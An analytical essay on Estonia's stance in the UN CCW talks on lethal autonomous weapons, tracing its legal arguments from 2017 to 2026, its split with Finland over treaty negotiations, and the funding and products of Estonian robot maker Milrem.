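# Estonia's position on lethal autonomous weapons and what it means for Milrem Robotics

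## The UN talks on autonomous weapons, Estonia and Milrem

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Since 2014 states have discussed them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts particular weapons on humanitarian grounds. Estonia, a Baltic state that borders Russia, has taken part in the formal talks since 2017, arguing that existing law covers these weapons and that humans must keep control of them. Milrem Robotics, which is based in Estonia, makes unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs), some of which carry weapons.

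It is hard to tell whether Estonia's diplomacy serves Milrem. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so a state that opposes a new treaty can get its way without doing anything if another state blocks it. Much of the public money behind Milrem's best-known projects also comes from the EU rather than the Estonian government.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

A soldier operating an armed ground robot from a distance watches its camera picture, decides that a figure in it is an enemy combatant, and fires the robot's machine gun. The robot may have driven itself to the spot, but the soldier chose the target. A drone with a warhead may instead circle over an area until its sensor detects an air-defence radar, and then dive on it. Someone launched the drone and set the kind of signal it should look for, but nobody chose that particular radar.

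A weapon's critical functions are selecting a target and applying force to it. The soldier performs both in the first case, and the machine performs both in the second. Driving, navigating and observing are not critical functions. This matters a good deal to a maker of ground robots, because a vehicle can drive itself through a forest without becoming an autonomous weapon.

Idarand, a former Estonian foreign ministry official, showed in *Reining in Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that the two most widely used definitions are based on these functions. Idarand wrote the study for the International Centre for Defence and Security, a Tallinn think tank. The US Defense Department's definition covers weapons that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses nearly the same words, and both definitions cover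 some weapons already in service, including the radar-hunting drone. Arguments over definitions in Geneva are usually about whom a treaty would bind. In 2018 China proposed a much narrower definition, covering only weapons that are free of human control through their entire task, are indiscriminate in their effects, and can learn by themselves. Idarand points out that such weapons would already be illegal, so a ban on them would change nothing, and every less extreme system would escape regulation.

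The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the CCW body that has handled the subject since 2017, agreed on a working description of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) only in September 2026. Under an earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention counts as a LAWS even if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. On the day of adoption, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that the test is what a system can do, regardless of its designers' purpose, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. On that reading, an armed robot whose software can select and engage targets would count even if its maker sold it as a remotely operated vehicle. The description remains open to revision, and a legal commentary published in October 2026, EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing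 Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), was subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?"

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to the soldier's robot and the drone alike, and ThePrint reported in March 2026 that states agree on this. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. Under proportionality, they must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive relative to the military gain. Precaution requires them to take feasible steps to check the target and spare civilians. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of an army that borrows a civilian bus to move troops and then returns it. A weapon still set to attack that bus could break these rules by striking a civilian object. The ICRC therefore wants states to allow autonomous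 weapons only against things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and to ban those that target people.

Meaningful human control is the demand that a person keep real control over the use of force, but states disagree about what it requires. The GGE's 2025 draft instead uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures: limits on target types, on the duration and area of an operation and on the number of engagements, and a way to switch the weapon off in time. Turkey said on the record in September 2026 that it does not take such language to require constant direct control. Russia's delegate called human control important but added that each state should choose its own forms and methods, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A government that insists on human control therefore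 commits itself to rather little until it explains which decisions a person must make, and when.

The last term is the Article 36 review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to check whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty falls on the state, so a manufacturer cannot fulfil it, and it binds only parties to the protocol. Turkey, which is not a party, pointed this out. A software update can change a weapon after its review, so the GGE's draft would have states review again any modification that significantly affects how a system identifies, selects and engages targets.

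### How one state can stop the talks

In 2013 the parties to the CCW agreed to hold an informal meeting on lethal autonomous weapons. According to the Carnegie Council, France, then in the chair, proposed the four-day session of May 2014. UN Geneva's *United Nations Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Concludes* (2014) reported record attendance and called the meeting "the very first step". Two more informal meetings followed, in 2015 and 2016. The CCW's Fifth Review Conference then created the GGE, which first met from 13 to 17 November 2017. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, all the treaty's parties may attend, as may states outside it, international organisations and non-governmental groups.

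The CCW is a framework convention with five protocols on particular weapons, so states could add another on LAWS. But its 128 parties decide by consensus, not by majority as the UN General Assembly does, so a text passes only if none of them objects. The consensus rule also applies to the GGE's reports and mandates. In 2021 the group could not even agree on how to describe its own deliberations. Stanciuc reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) that Russia blocked formal treaty negotiations in November 2026 and that the parties settled for more talks until 2028.

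The need for consensus also shapes the texts that are adopted. In 2023 the parties asked the GGE to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", a phrase that both supporters and opponents of a treaty could accept. Over the next three years, In den Bosch ran 30 days of formal meetings on a rolling text, a draft he revised as delegations objected or came to agree. Earlier versions included the restriction to military objectives that the ICRC wanted, but it was gone by the summer of 2026. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The following week, at a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

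Estonia has the same formal power as Russia to block agreement at the talks, but it has had little need to use it because larger states already oppose a treaty. The results of the talks are therefore poor evidence of what Estonia wants. Its own statements and working papers, and the states it joins in making proposals, are better evidence.

### Who wants a treaty

By 2018 delegations had proposed four options: a legally binding instrument, a political declaration, further discussion of how existing obligations apply, and no new legal measures. Delegations have split roughly into two camps over these options.

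States in the first camp want a binding treaty. Idarand counted 30 of them at the start of 2023. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). These figures are not directly comparable, because Idarand's 30 supported a prohibition on producing and deploying LAWS, whereas a state could join the 70 by agreeing to negotiate on a draft that contains a good deal of existing law. Support has still grown, and the ICRC, which wants stricter rules than the draft contains, also urged states to start negotiating from it.

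The second camp holds that existing law is sufficient or prefers non-binding measures. Idarand placed Estonia in this camp in 2023, among states that considered the legal framework adequate but would accept non-binding additions if necessary. Russia and the United States also oppose a new binding instrument, though positions within the camp differ. Russia's delegate said in September 2026 that there were no convincing arguments for any additional restrictions, and spoke of the "big advantages" of LAWS. Turkey accepted the GGE's report on the understanding that it would not become a step towards a treaty. A state may join this camp because it builds such weapons, because it fears an enemy that will ignore the rules, or because its lawyers think the rules already exist. Estonia may have reasons of all three kinds, so its motives cannot be inferred from its membership of the camp.

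### Milrem and the THeMIS

Milrem was founded in 2013. Its main product is the THeMIS, a low tracked vehicle with an open deck between the tracks for whatever equipment customers mount. It weighs 1,815 kg and carries a payload of 750 kg, according to *Milrem's UGV land-grab* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026), though these figures call for some caution because they come from an enthusiastic article on a technology site. *Dutch plant for combat-zone robots offers fresh supply pipeline for Ukraine* (Sprenger, 2026) describes three broad types: armed versions for assault, versions with sensors for reconnaissance, and cargo versions that haul equipment or bring out the wounded. An armed THeMIS under remote control corresponds to the soldier's robot in the earlier example. Whether any version comes closer to the radar-hunting drone depends almost entirely on the weapon station and software that a customer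 adds.

Ukrainian forces have used the THeMIS since 2022. Milrem, which has a commercial interest in the claim, reports that soldiers there find it reliable. The Dutch government was confident enough in the vehicle to pledge more than 100 to Ukraine. In March 2026 US soldiers practised patrols with a THeMIS at Grafenwöhr in Germany, and in June Milrem and the Dutch company VDL Defentec opened an assembly line for the vehicle in Born, in the Netherlands. In October Hanwha Defence Australia bought one and signed a memorandum on further cooperation (Australian Defence Magazine, *Hanwha and Milrem Robotics to cooperate on UGVs*, 2026). Nexithon Technologies counts 21 countries, but that total combines operational use with participation in robotics programmes, so fewer than 21 armies depend on the vehicle. Milrem is no longer Estonian-owned; its new owner is the Emirati Edge Group (Gosselin-Malo,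 *Estonian military robot maker weighs production in Ukraine*, 2024).

### What Estonia paid for, and what the EU paid for

The Estonian state was interested in military robots before Milrem existed. In the mid-2000s the Ministry of Defence funded research that seemed fruitless at the time but laid the groundwork for the drones and ground vehicles of the next decade, according to Jermalavičius and Hurt (2021), in *Defence Innovation*. Under its defence industrial policy for 2013 to 2022, the ministry held an annual competition for companies seeking development grants. The budget for the whole sector was €600,000 a year, with grants capped at €200,000 each, and the key criterion was whether the product would sell abroad.

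Three of the grants up to 2021 were clearly for ground robots. A 2014 grant funded an unmanned hybrid vehicle with better off-road capacity, one in 2016 a control system and virtual training environment for a multi-purpose UGV, and one in 2020 a surveillance system mounted on a UGV. Jermalavičius and Hurt list the projects without the recipients or the sums. Even if Milrem won all three at the full €200,000 each, it received €600,000 from this source in eight years. The ministry also funded work on a loitering munition and on the airframe of a low-cost attack drone. Those weapons are more central to the Geneva debate than a cargo robot is, so a search for an industrial motive should probably include the drone makers as well as Milrem.

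A grant did not guarantee Milrem an order. Estonia's entire defence research budget in 2019 was €3.1 million, and its procurement officials preferred to buy tested equipment on the open market. The armed forces could, however, offer to test Milrem's equipment. By 2021 they had tested the THeMIS extensively in Mali, where Estonian troops served in a French-led operation, and with conscript units at home. Jermalavičius and Hurt found that these trials dealt mainly with technical questions and that the army still lacked a clear idea of how the robot would fit into its tactics. The trials still helped Milrem, because foreign buyers like to see that the armed forces of a company's home country have used its product.

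Estonia gave diplomatic help mostly through the European Union. While Estonia held the presidency of the EU Council in the second half of 2017, when the GGE first met, its defence ministry prepared Estonian companies for the EU's new defence funding programmes. Estonia also became the lead nation for the ground-robot project in Permanent Structured Cooperation, the framework through which EU members jointly develop military capabilities. An Estonian industry cluster, launched in 2019 with EU regional funds, aimed to raise defence exports tenfold by 2029.

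The large sums came through these European channels. In late 2020 a consortium led by Milrem won €32.6 million for iMUGS, the Integrated Modular Unmanned Ground System, from the programme that preceded the European Defence Fund. Companies and research bodies from Estonia, Germany, Belgium, Finland, France and Spain were to design a common architecture for units that mix crewed and uncrewed vehicles, covering communications, sensors, payloads and algorithms. Jermalavičius and Hurt do not say how much of the money came from the EU and how much from national governments. The total is more than fifty times the most that Milrem could have won in the three grants, though the whole consortium shared it.

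The project ended in 2023. The European Defence Fund awarded nearly €50 million to its larger successor, iMUGS2, which has 29 partners from 15 countries, again with Milrem as coordinator. Invest in Estonia's *Estonian Milrem Robotics leads €50M European defence initiative*, a promotional page from the state investment agency, describes Milrem itself as winning the €50 million. An even split would give each partner about €1.7 million, though a coordinator may well get more. Work began in November 2025, and Shephard's *Trans-European iMUGS2 uncrewed systems programme set for three-day exercise in 2028* puts the final demonstration in Norway, with a third stage already under consideration.

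Estonian defence funding has grown too. The same agency mentions a €100 million national Defence Fund and a pledge to spend at least 5 per cent of GDP on defence, without tying either to Milrem. The Estonian Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy for Estonia* (2025) makes a stronger local defence industry one of its three objectives and reserves 30 to 50 per cent of the annual research budget in the 2026–2035 defence plan for military AI. More than a dozen Estonian defence companies develop or use AI in their products, so Milrem will have competition for that money.

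## 2017 to 2021: Estonia argues that existing law is enough

Estonian diplomats made most of their case within a year, from April 2018 to March 2019. Lewis (2020), in *A Compilation of Materials Apparently Reflective of States’ Views*, lists no Estonian statement from the GGE's first session in November 2017. Lewis dates two statements to April 2017, but they belong to the April 2018 session, since the group had not yet met in April 2017. Estonia spoke on definitions and human control at the April 2018 session. In August it returned to both subjects, gave its views on regulation, and presented a working paper with Finland. It argued that a state which applies IHL properly already has to keep enough control over its weapons, and that nobody had yet shown the need for a new treaty.

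### Policy before definitions

In 2018 delegations disagreed about whether they had to define LAWS before acting on them. Belgium thought effective measures required a common understanding first. *Crunch Time* (Kayser and Beck 2018), a survey of European positions for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, reports that Estonia argued states should first agree on the most appropriate solution and that "policy should drive definitions". Estonia also argued at the April session that neither a definition nor an agreed list of characteristics should predetermine later policy, according to Idarand, who, like Lewis, misdates the remarks to 2017.

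China's narrow definition, from the same session, shows why the order matters, because accepting it would have meant settling for a ban without effect. But Estonia's order also has a drawback, since states can hardly agree on a solution while they disagree about the problem. A government content with existing law loses nothing if both questions stay open. Even Idarand, who considers a treaty unnecessary, thinks states should agree on a definition before they regulate or ban anything.

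In August Estonia added that technical definitions date quickly because they reflect only the current understanding of the technology. It proposed looking instead at the level and quality of human involvement and at the functions people delegate to a weapon. Its own working definition was short and close to the ICRC's.

Estonia also held that autonomy belongs to particular functions of a weapon and comes in degrees. It therefore argued that platforms relying on a human operator for real-time targeting decisions should fall outside the Geneva talks. That would exclude an armed THeMIS whose weapon was under remote control, even if the vehicle drove itself. Estonia was much less definite about weapons that do not rely on an operator in this way. It said the hard part was finding the point at which autonomy becomes a legal or ethical problem, and suggested that studying how people and machines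 interact was a more promising approach.

Several of these ideas appear in the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), where the delegations noted that definitions should not prejudge policy, that autonomy is a spectrum, and that purely technical characteristics may not be enough to identify LAWS. This is weak evidence of Estonian influence, since Bulgaria, for one, had also warned against prejudging policy.

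### The working paper with Finland

The joint paper, "Categorizing lethal autonomous weapons systems" (CCW/GGE.2/2018/WP.2), is dated 24 August 2018, three days before the August session opened. Its subtitle describes it as "a technical and legal perspective". Lewis and Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* record the paper without describing its contents, and a campaign group that praised it at the session mentioned only its criticism of complex definitions. None of these accounts lists the categories or explains why the two governments set aside the "fully autonomous" weapon, so only the outline of the argument is clear.

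The definitions in use at the time help explain the complaint. A British doctrine publication of 2017 reserved "autonomous" for systems that can understand higher-level intent, and Idarand observes that no such weapon exists or seems realistic in the foreseeable future. Russia proposed a working definition of "fully-autonomous systems" for the August session. Estonia's statements suggest a likely reason for avoiding that phrase. If autonomy comes in degrees and varies by function, it is hard to say when a weapon becomes fully autonomous, and a rule about such weapons might apply to none.

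The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of scientists and scholars that wants a ban, praised the paper. ICRAC (2018) agreed with Estonia and Finland that complex definitions were leading the talks in the wrong direction, but it thought a simple definition made a ban easier. A ban that covers only the selection of targets and the application of violent force would not affect civilian robotics or non-lethal military uses, which makes the worry about holding back innovation much weaker. ICRAC endorsed only the paper's criticism of complex definitions, and that criticism is not an argument against a treaty.

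ICRAC also defined control. In every attack, a commander or operator should know the situation in the target area, think actively about the target with enough time to deliberate, and have a quick way to call the attack off. ICRAC warned states not to mistake weapons reviews and good design for human control, while Estonia argued something close to the opposite in the same week.

### Human control as a means of obeying the law

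The chair of the 2018 talks, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, had drawn a diagram of the stages at which people influence a weapon, from research and development through testing, deployment and command to its use and, if necessary, the decision to abort. Delegates called these stages "touchpoints". Estonia argued in 2018 that human activity at all of them must together ensure the control that IHL requires. It said that how much human involvement each stage needs would depend on the weapon's capabilities and intended use, but that the decision to use the weapon in a conflict was perhaps the most critical.

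Estonia added that operators can sometimes gain control over force by giving up some of their ability to adjust it, and cited precision-guided munitions as an example. A pilot who releases a guided bomb no longer decides each turn it makes, but the bomb is more likely to land where the pilot wanted.

The Permanent Mission of Estonia's *Statement by Estonia* (2019), delivered at the session of 25 to 29 March, makes the argument most fully. It answers the objection that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate because they cannot tell lawful targets from unlawful ones or judge whether civilian harm is proportionate. Estonia called this objection puzzling and replied that international law binds states and people, not weapons. The GGE had accepted a similar point the year before, when it agreed that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine and that policymakers should not anthropomorphise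 these technologies.

This reply answers only one version of the objection. A critic can accept that weapons have no legal duties and still think that a particular weapon is too crude to aim only at military targets. IHL has long prohibited weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, so Estonia also needed a test for the weapon itself. Under the test it offered, a state must determine that an operator can use the system consistently with IHL before deploying it.

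Commanders and operators must also be confident, each time they rely on an autonomous function, that the system will not cause breaches of the law or other unintended consequences, given its fixed and programmable features and the situation at that moment. Estonia treated this as part of the duty of precaution. The drone that hunts air-defence radars would probably pass the state's test, because an army can use it lawfully over open country that holds only enemy batteries. But a commander who launched it near a civilian airport with a similar radar might fail to meet the duty of precaution.

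The statement's opening passage, on human control, rests on the same view of the law. In it, Estonia denied that the need for such control comes from "any discrete rule of international law" and called control a practical means of ensuring that the use of force is lawful. Estonia said that people must exercise enough control for the weapon to operate lawfully, and that the kind of control will vary with the weapon and its surroundings. This standard sets no minimum level of control. A system that shoots down incoming missiles over an empty sea might need very little control to stay lawful, while a robot that fires in a town might need a person to approve each shot.

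In 2018, Estonia had called ultimate human control over life-and-death decisions a moral and ethical imperative as well as a requirement that follows from IHL, as quoted by Kayser and Beck. The legal claim fits the March 2019 statement well enough, since a duty can follow from the general rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution without being a separate rule. But the later statement leaves out the moral claim. This matters because a moral imperative would require human control even if a machine could comply with the law by itself, whereas control that is only a means of compliance would then be unnecessary.

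The last step of the argument restates the idea of touchpoints in legal terms. Estonia held that compliance takes a series of human interactions with a weapon, and that these must together provide the necessary control, "rather than any of them considered in isolation". It recommended an Australian working paper on a "system of control" as an example of how this could work. It follows from Estonia's position that no single human act, including approving the target, is required in every case.

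### What Estonia would accept instead of a treaty

*Convergence?*, the next edition of the PAX survey, reports that Estonia was "not convinced" of the need for a new legally binding instrument at the March 2019 session (Kayser and Beck, 2019). Estonia described IHL as robust and able to deal with new technologies. In August 2018 it had supported this view with a comparison to cyber operations, arguing that the main rules of IHL govern them effectively even though states wrote those rules before such operations existed. The comparison has some substance. The *Tallinn Manual*, a guide written by experts, sets out how existing law applies in cyberspace, and the United Kingdom later cited it as a model when it proposed a similar document on autonomous weapons. However, such a manual records lawyers' interpretations of the law and is not legally binding.

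Estonia conceded that weapons with autonomous functions can create uncertainty about how to interpret and apply the law, and that states should discuss this further. It also supported a document of principles, perhaps a political declaration like the one France and Germany had proposed in 2018. It expected states to agree, among other things, that IHL applies fully to all weapon systems and that governments should take practical steps to check whether they can use new weapons lawfully. This was a middle position. In their 2018 survey, Kayser and Beck list Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States as the states that thought it too early for any concrete measures. The European Parliament, by contrast, had voted in September 2018 to call for treaty negotiations, by a majority of 82 per cent.

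In November 2019 the CCW's parties adopted eleven guiding principles. Ten came from the previous year's report. The new one concerned human–machine interaction, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, links its addition to the growing attention to human control. The principles already included the two points on which Estonia had expected agreement. A declaration that repeated them would have required no concession from Estonia, so its support for such a declaration is weak evidence of how much restraint it was willing to accept.

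### AI that finds targets for people

Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a written contribution from Estonia for the session of September and October 2021. Idarand dates Estonia's remarks on the chair's draft paper to 9 September. Estonia proposed in these remarks to include AI that forms one part of a larger "system of systems" and supplies information about targets, even where people make decisions based on that information.

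The proposal is in tension with Estonia's 2018 position, which placed remotely operated ground robots outside the talks because a person made the targeting decision in real time. If software now marks a figure on that person's screen as an enemy combatant, the person still decides, but the software would fall within the scope that Estonia proposed in 2021. The change does follow from the 2019 argument that control is the sum of many human interventions. If that is right, it makes sense to examine whatever shapes human judgement, and an operator who accepts every suggestion on the screen adds little control. ICRAC had raised this problem in 2018, when it urged states to study the biases that arise when people use machines to select targets.

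The proposal's effect on the treaty debate is harder to judge. A wider scope could lead to stricter scrutiny of military AI, but it could also make a binding agreement more difficult to reach because the agreement would cover many more systems. Idarand describes the proposal's breadth but does not explain its purpose.

### The objections, and how Estonia might answer them

Belgium argued at the same session in March 2019 that the longer an autonomous weapon operates and the further it can move, the less certain its users are about when, where and why it will attack. Human Rights Watch (2018), which wants a treaty, had argued that nobody can program a machine in advance to respond properly to every complex situation, and that weighing civilian harm against military advantage takes human judgement. Estonia has a good legal answer, which is that a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will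 do cannot be confident that its attacks will be lawful, and so may not use it.

In practice the answer depends on who judges that confidence. Austria complained in 2019 that Article 36 reviews provide no clear common standard, because each state assesses a weapon from its own perspective and different states would probably reach different results. Estonia's test leaves the same gap, because careful and reckless armies can both declare themselves confident. Estonia could reply that a treaty would not stop the reckless army either. Idarand makes a version of this point, arguing that after an attack it is very difficult to establish whether a weapon was operating autonomously or by remote control. But that difficulty affects existing law just as much, because Estonia's rule for commanders also depends on what the weapon was doing at the time.

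Human Rights Watch argued that it would be legally difficult and often unfair to hold a person responsible for a robot's unforeseeable actions. A commander might use a weapon that has passed every test, in the conditions it was designed for, and it might still destroy an ambulance. On Estonia's account, that commander took the required precautions and broke no rule. Estonia could reply that ordinary missiles also go astray and that the state remains answerable. That reply is reasonable for a rare malfunction, but less convincing if the way the system recognises targets regularly causes such mistakes. Treating control as a sum of interventions makes responsibility harder to assign, because designers, testers, commanders and operators each contribute a part and can each blame the others.

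The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) came closest to Estonia's reasoning. *Human control for human rights* (Acheson, 2018) reports that, at the August 2018 session, the ICRC argued that international humanitarian law requires those who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks to make certain judgements when they launch one. Estonia used almost the same words that year to describe who must obey the law, but the two differed over how much a person may decide beforehand. For Estonia, a person can make most of these judgements when deciding to use the weapon. If a drone circles for six hours before it finds a radar, that decision is six hours old when the drone attacks, and a school bus may have stopped beside the target. Estonia's formula might then require a link to an operator, a shorter flight or a smaller search area. The treaty's supporters want states to agree on these sensible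 limits in advance, whereas Estonia would leave them to each army's reading of the law.

Estonia has the least to say about dignity. Human Rights Watch argued that a machine cannot appreciate the value of a human life, so letting it decide whom to kill undermines the dignity of those people. The ICRC warned in April 2018 that the loss of human agency and dignity and the diffusion of moral responsibility might rule out autonomous weapons against people, and ICRC (2021) repeated the passage in the notes to its formal position. These objections apply even to a weapon that never breaks IHL, so Estonia cannot answer them by showing that a weapon can be used lawfully. Estonia might reply that an artillery shell does not consider its victims either, or that a more precise weapon would spare civilians, as its example of guided munitions implies. A critic would answer that a gunner at least decided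 to fire at those people. Estonia had accepted part of the critics' case in 2018 by calling human control a moral imperative, but under the argument it made a year later, that imperative requires nothing beyond compliance with the law.

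## 2021 to 2026: Estonia and Finland join different groups

In December 2021 Finland joined sixteen states that were dissatisfied with the Geneva talks. Estonia did not, although the two governments had written a working paper together three years earlier. One missing signature is weak evidence of disagreement, because a government may stay out of a joint statement over a single sentence or a late reply from its capital. In 2024 and 2025, however, Estonia and Finland kept backing different proposals. Those proposals suggest that they disagreed mainly about whether to start negotiations, and less about what the rules should contain.

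### The draft articles Estonia co-sponsored

The proposal that Estonia supported began as *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems*, which Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted to the GGE in March 2023. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland joined them for the 2024 version (CCW/GGE.1/2024/WP.10), according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Czechia became the eleventh sponsor in 2025 (CCW/GGE.1/2025/WP.7), according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The title stayed the same, though the sponsors may have changed some of the wording after 2023. Because Estonia joined an existing proposal, its signature shows that it agreed with the approach, not that it drafted any of the text.

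The 2023 version covers only weapons that can perform both critical functions without an operator, so it leaves out software that only finds targets for a human operator, which Estonia had wanted to include in 2021. Estonia may have changed its mind or accepted a narrower scope to get a joint text.

Article 1 begins by banning weapons that nobody could ever use lawfully. Developers must not design an autonomous weapon to target civilians, spread terror among them, or carry out attacks that would "invariably" cause excessive civilian harm. They also must not design one whose commanders and operators would not be responsible for its attacks. The word "invariably" makes the ban on excessive harm very narrow. It would allow a weapon that would kill many civilians in a town but harm none on the open sea, and it would also allow the drone that hunts air-defence radars.

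The same article also requires developers to make weapons whose effects commanders can anticipate and control well enough to comply with the principles of distinction and proportionality. Developers should test a weapon rigorously for the conditions armies expect to use it in, and states should review its legality. They should also consider limits on the types of target, the duration of an operation and the area it covers, and ways to reduce automation bias, the tendency of operators to trust a machine's output too readily.

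Under Articles 2 to 5, the people who use the weapon must rely on its autonomous functions in good faith and with due diligence. Whether that reliance is lawful may depend on how well the function should perform, what the alternatives are and how urgent the situation is. Commanders must intend to strike "specific or potential targets" that are military objectives, so the officer who launches the drone need not know which radar it will hit. But in weighing the likely harm, that officer should consider whether civilians will be in the area at any time while the drone is operating, which means the full six hours for a drone that can circle that long.

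The articles mention monitoring the weapon only as one of several possible precautions, alongside warning civilians or choosing another time or place. None of them requires a person to approve each target. Commanders may need to consider using an autonomous weapon if that is a feasible way to spare civilians. Estonia made a similar argument about guided munitions in 2018.

Under the sixth article, on accountability, states should deploy these weapons only within a responsible chain of human command, train their personnel, and investigate incidents that may have broken the law. They should also provide controls that operators can readily understand and rules of engagement that limit how the weapons are used.

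### Restating the law in more detail

Article 7 states that the articles "neither create, nor authorize derogation from, any legal obligation", and that their purpose is to clarify what IHL already requires and specify ways of meeting those requirements. The United States explained the proposal in the same way in a submission to the UN, arguing that IHL already provides the framework for LAWS and that states should spell out how its rules apply to these weapons.

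The ban on certain designs comes closest to a new rule, since the law that the sponsors cite in Article 1 prohibits using such weapons but not designing them. Under Article 7, however, the ban has no legal force of its own. The articles mostly add detail, such as provisions on automation bias and self-deactivation, which the general rules of IHL do not mention. A government that had endorsed the articles would find it harder to defend a weapon it had never properly tested, though it would face more embarrassment than legal liability.

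The draft articles therefore fit Estonia's earlier position well. In 2019 Estonia was unconvinced that states needed a new binding instrument, but it conceded that the law could be uncertain and supported a document of principles. The articles are a longer and more practical version of such a document. Estonia moved from general principles to specific measures, some of which would take an army time and money, but it did not move towards a treaty.

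Treaty supporters could object that a text like this contains only measures its sponsors believe they already follow. That seems largely right, but armies with fewer lawyers might still learn something from the list, and states might eventually adopt it in their military manuals. Enforcement is the harder problem, because a state that ignored the measures could correctly say that the articles had never bound it.

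### What Finland signed

Finland submitted a different 2025 paper, on the "human element" (CCW/GGE.1/2025/WP.4), with Bulgaria, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. None of these partners sponsored the draft articles. Reaching Critical Will lists the paper but does not describe its proposals, so the listing is better evidence of whom Finland worked with than of how much human control Finland wanted.

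In September 2025 Finland supported the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), which Brazil delivered on behalf of 39 parties and three observer states. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) then submitted a paper on behalf of 42 parties and two observers to the November meeting of the CCW's parties (CCW/MSP/2025/WP.5). Finland was on both lists of supporters, and Estonia was on neither.

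The 42 parties called the rolling text a work in progress but a "sufficient basis for negotiations" on an instrument. They hoped to resolve the remaining differences before the GGE's mandate ended in 2026 and to settle any that were left during the negotiations. They also endorsed the text's "two-tier" approach of prohibiting some LAWS and restricting the design and use of others. The 42 included ten of the eleven sponsors of the "human element" paper, all but the Netherlands, whose ambassador was chairing the GGE. None of the eleven sponsors of the 2025 draft articles joined.

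Like the draft articles, the GGE on LAWS's rolling text of 18 December 2025, a month after the paper, prohibits the use of weapons that cannot comply with IHL and calls for testing, training, legal reviews and limits on operations. The rolling text is stricter in a few places. States are to refrain from manufacturing, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that they cannot use lawfully, whereas the 2023 draft articles deal with design and development. States should also prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning, and should confine LAWS to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

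The December text characterised a LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. For a ground robot, this probably means that the vehicle, a weapon station from another supplier and the targeting software would count as one system if they worked together. A system that can also be used without killing anyone, such as to destroy equipment, would still count as a LAWS. But the draft allowed for certain types of system to be excluded later, and the group understood that no part was agreed until everything was.

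### How far apart the two governments were

Signing the November paper did not commit Finland to a treaty, because the 42 parties asked for negotiations on "an instrument" without specifying that it should be binding. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a briefing paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (Creutz, 2026), says that Finland supports the two-tier approach but has not stated clearly whether it wants a treaty. It says that Estonia "objects to a LAWS treaty".

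Estonia and Finland agreed on the GGE as the forum for talks. In May 2025 both joined a statement by 21 countries, which Australia delivered at UN consultations in New York. The Australian Mission to the United Nations' *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) records their view that a process outside the GGE "would take us backwards rather than forwards". In November both also supported a joint paper by Australia (2025) on observers' access to CCW meetings. Estonia also worked with countries other than the sponsors of the draft articles. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it as a co-sponsor of another 2025 working paper with Denmark, Germany and Sweden, all of which were in Finland's group.

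Estonia's support for the Geneva forum opens it to a criticism that campaigners have made of the United Kingdom. Moyes (2025), in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, pointed out that the British government repeatedly calls the CCW its preferred forum but did not join the call to negotiate there. Estonia had likewise described the GGE as the international community's best chance, and then did not join the September statement. It could fairly answer that supporting a forum does not oblige a state to accept every text produced there. But a government that opposes both a treaty in Geneva and a process anywhere else leaves the treaty's supporters without a forum in which to negotiate it.

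NATO membership cannot explain the split, since Brazil's list includes sixteen NATO members. The landmine ban cannot explain it either, though Estonia's reasons for leaving the ban show how its government thinks about arms treaties. Estonia joined the Ottawa Convention, which prohibits anti-personnel mines, in 2004, and its parliament voted to withdraw in 2025. As Militarnyi's *Turbulent Times* reports, foreign minister Margus Tsahkna argued that Russia, which is outside the convention, had used such mines extensively in Ukraine, and that Estonia "should not unilaterally limit its armament capabilities". He added that Estonia remained committed to IHL.

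The same argument would count against a LAWS treaty that Russia refused to join, although Tsahkna was speaking only about mines. But Finland, like Estonia, borders Russia and began to leave the Ottawa Convention, and it still supported negotiations on LAWS. Fear of Russia may well be part of Estonia's reasoning, but it does not by itself explain why the two countries chose differently.

### The General Assembly votes

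Some states, frustrated with the GGE's pace, took the subject to the UN General Assembly in 2023. Russia cannot block a resolution there, but Assembly resolutions do not bind states as a treaty would. Human Rights Watch argued in January 2024 that the Assembly could also address issues that other discussions had overlooked, such as ethics, human rights law and the risk of an arms race.

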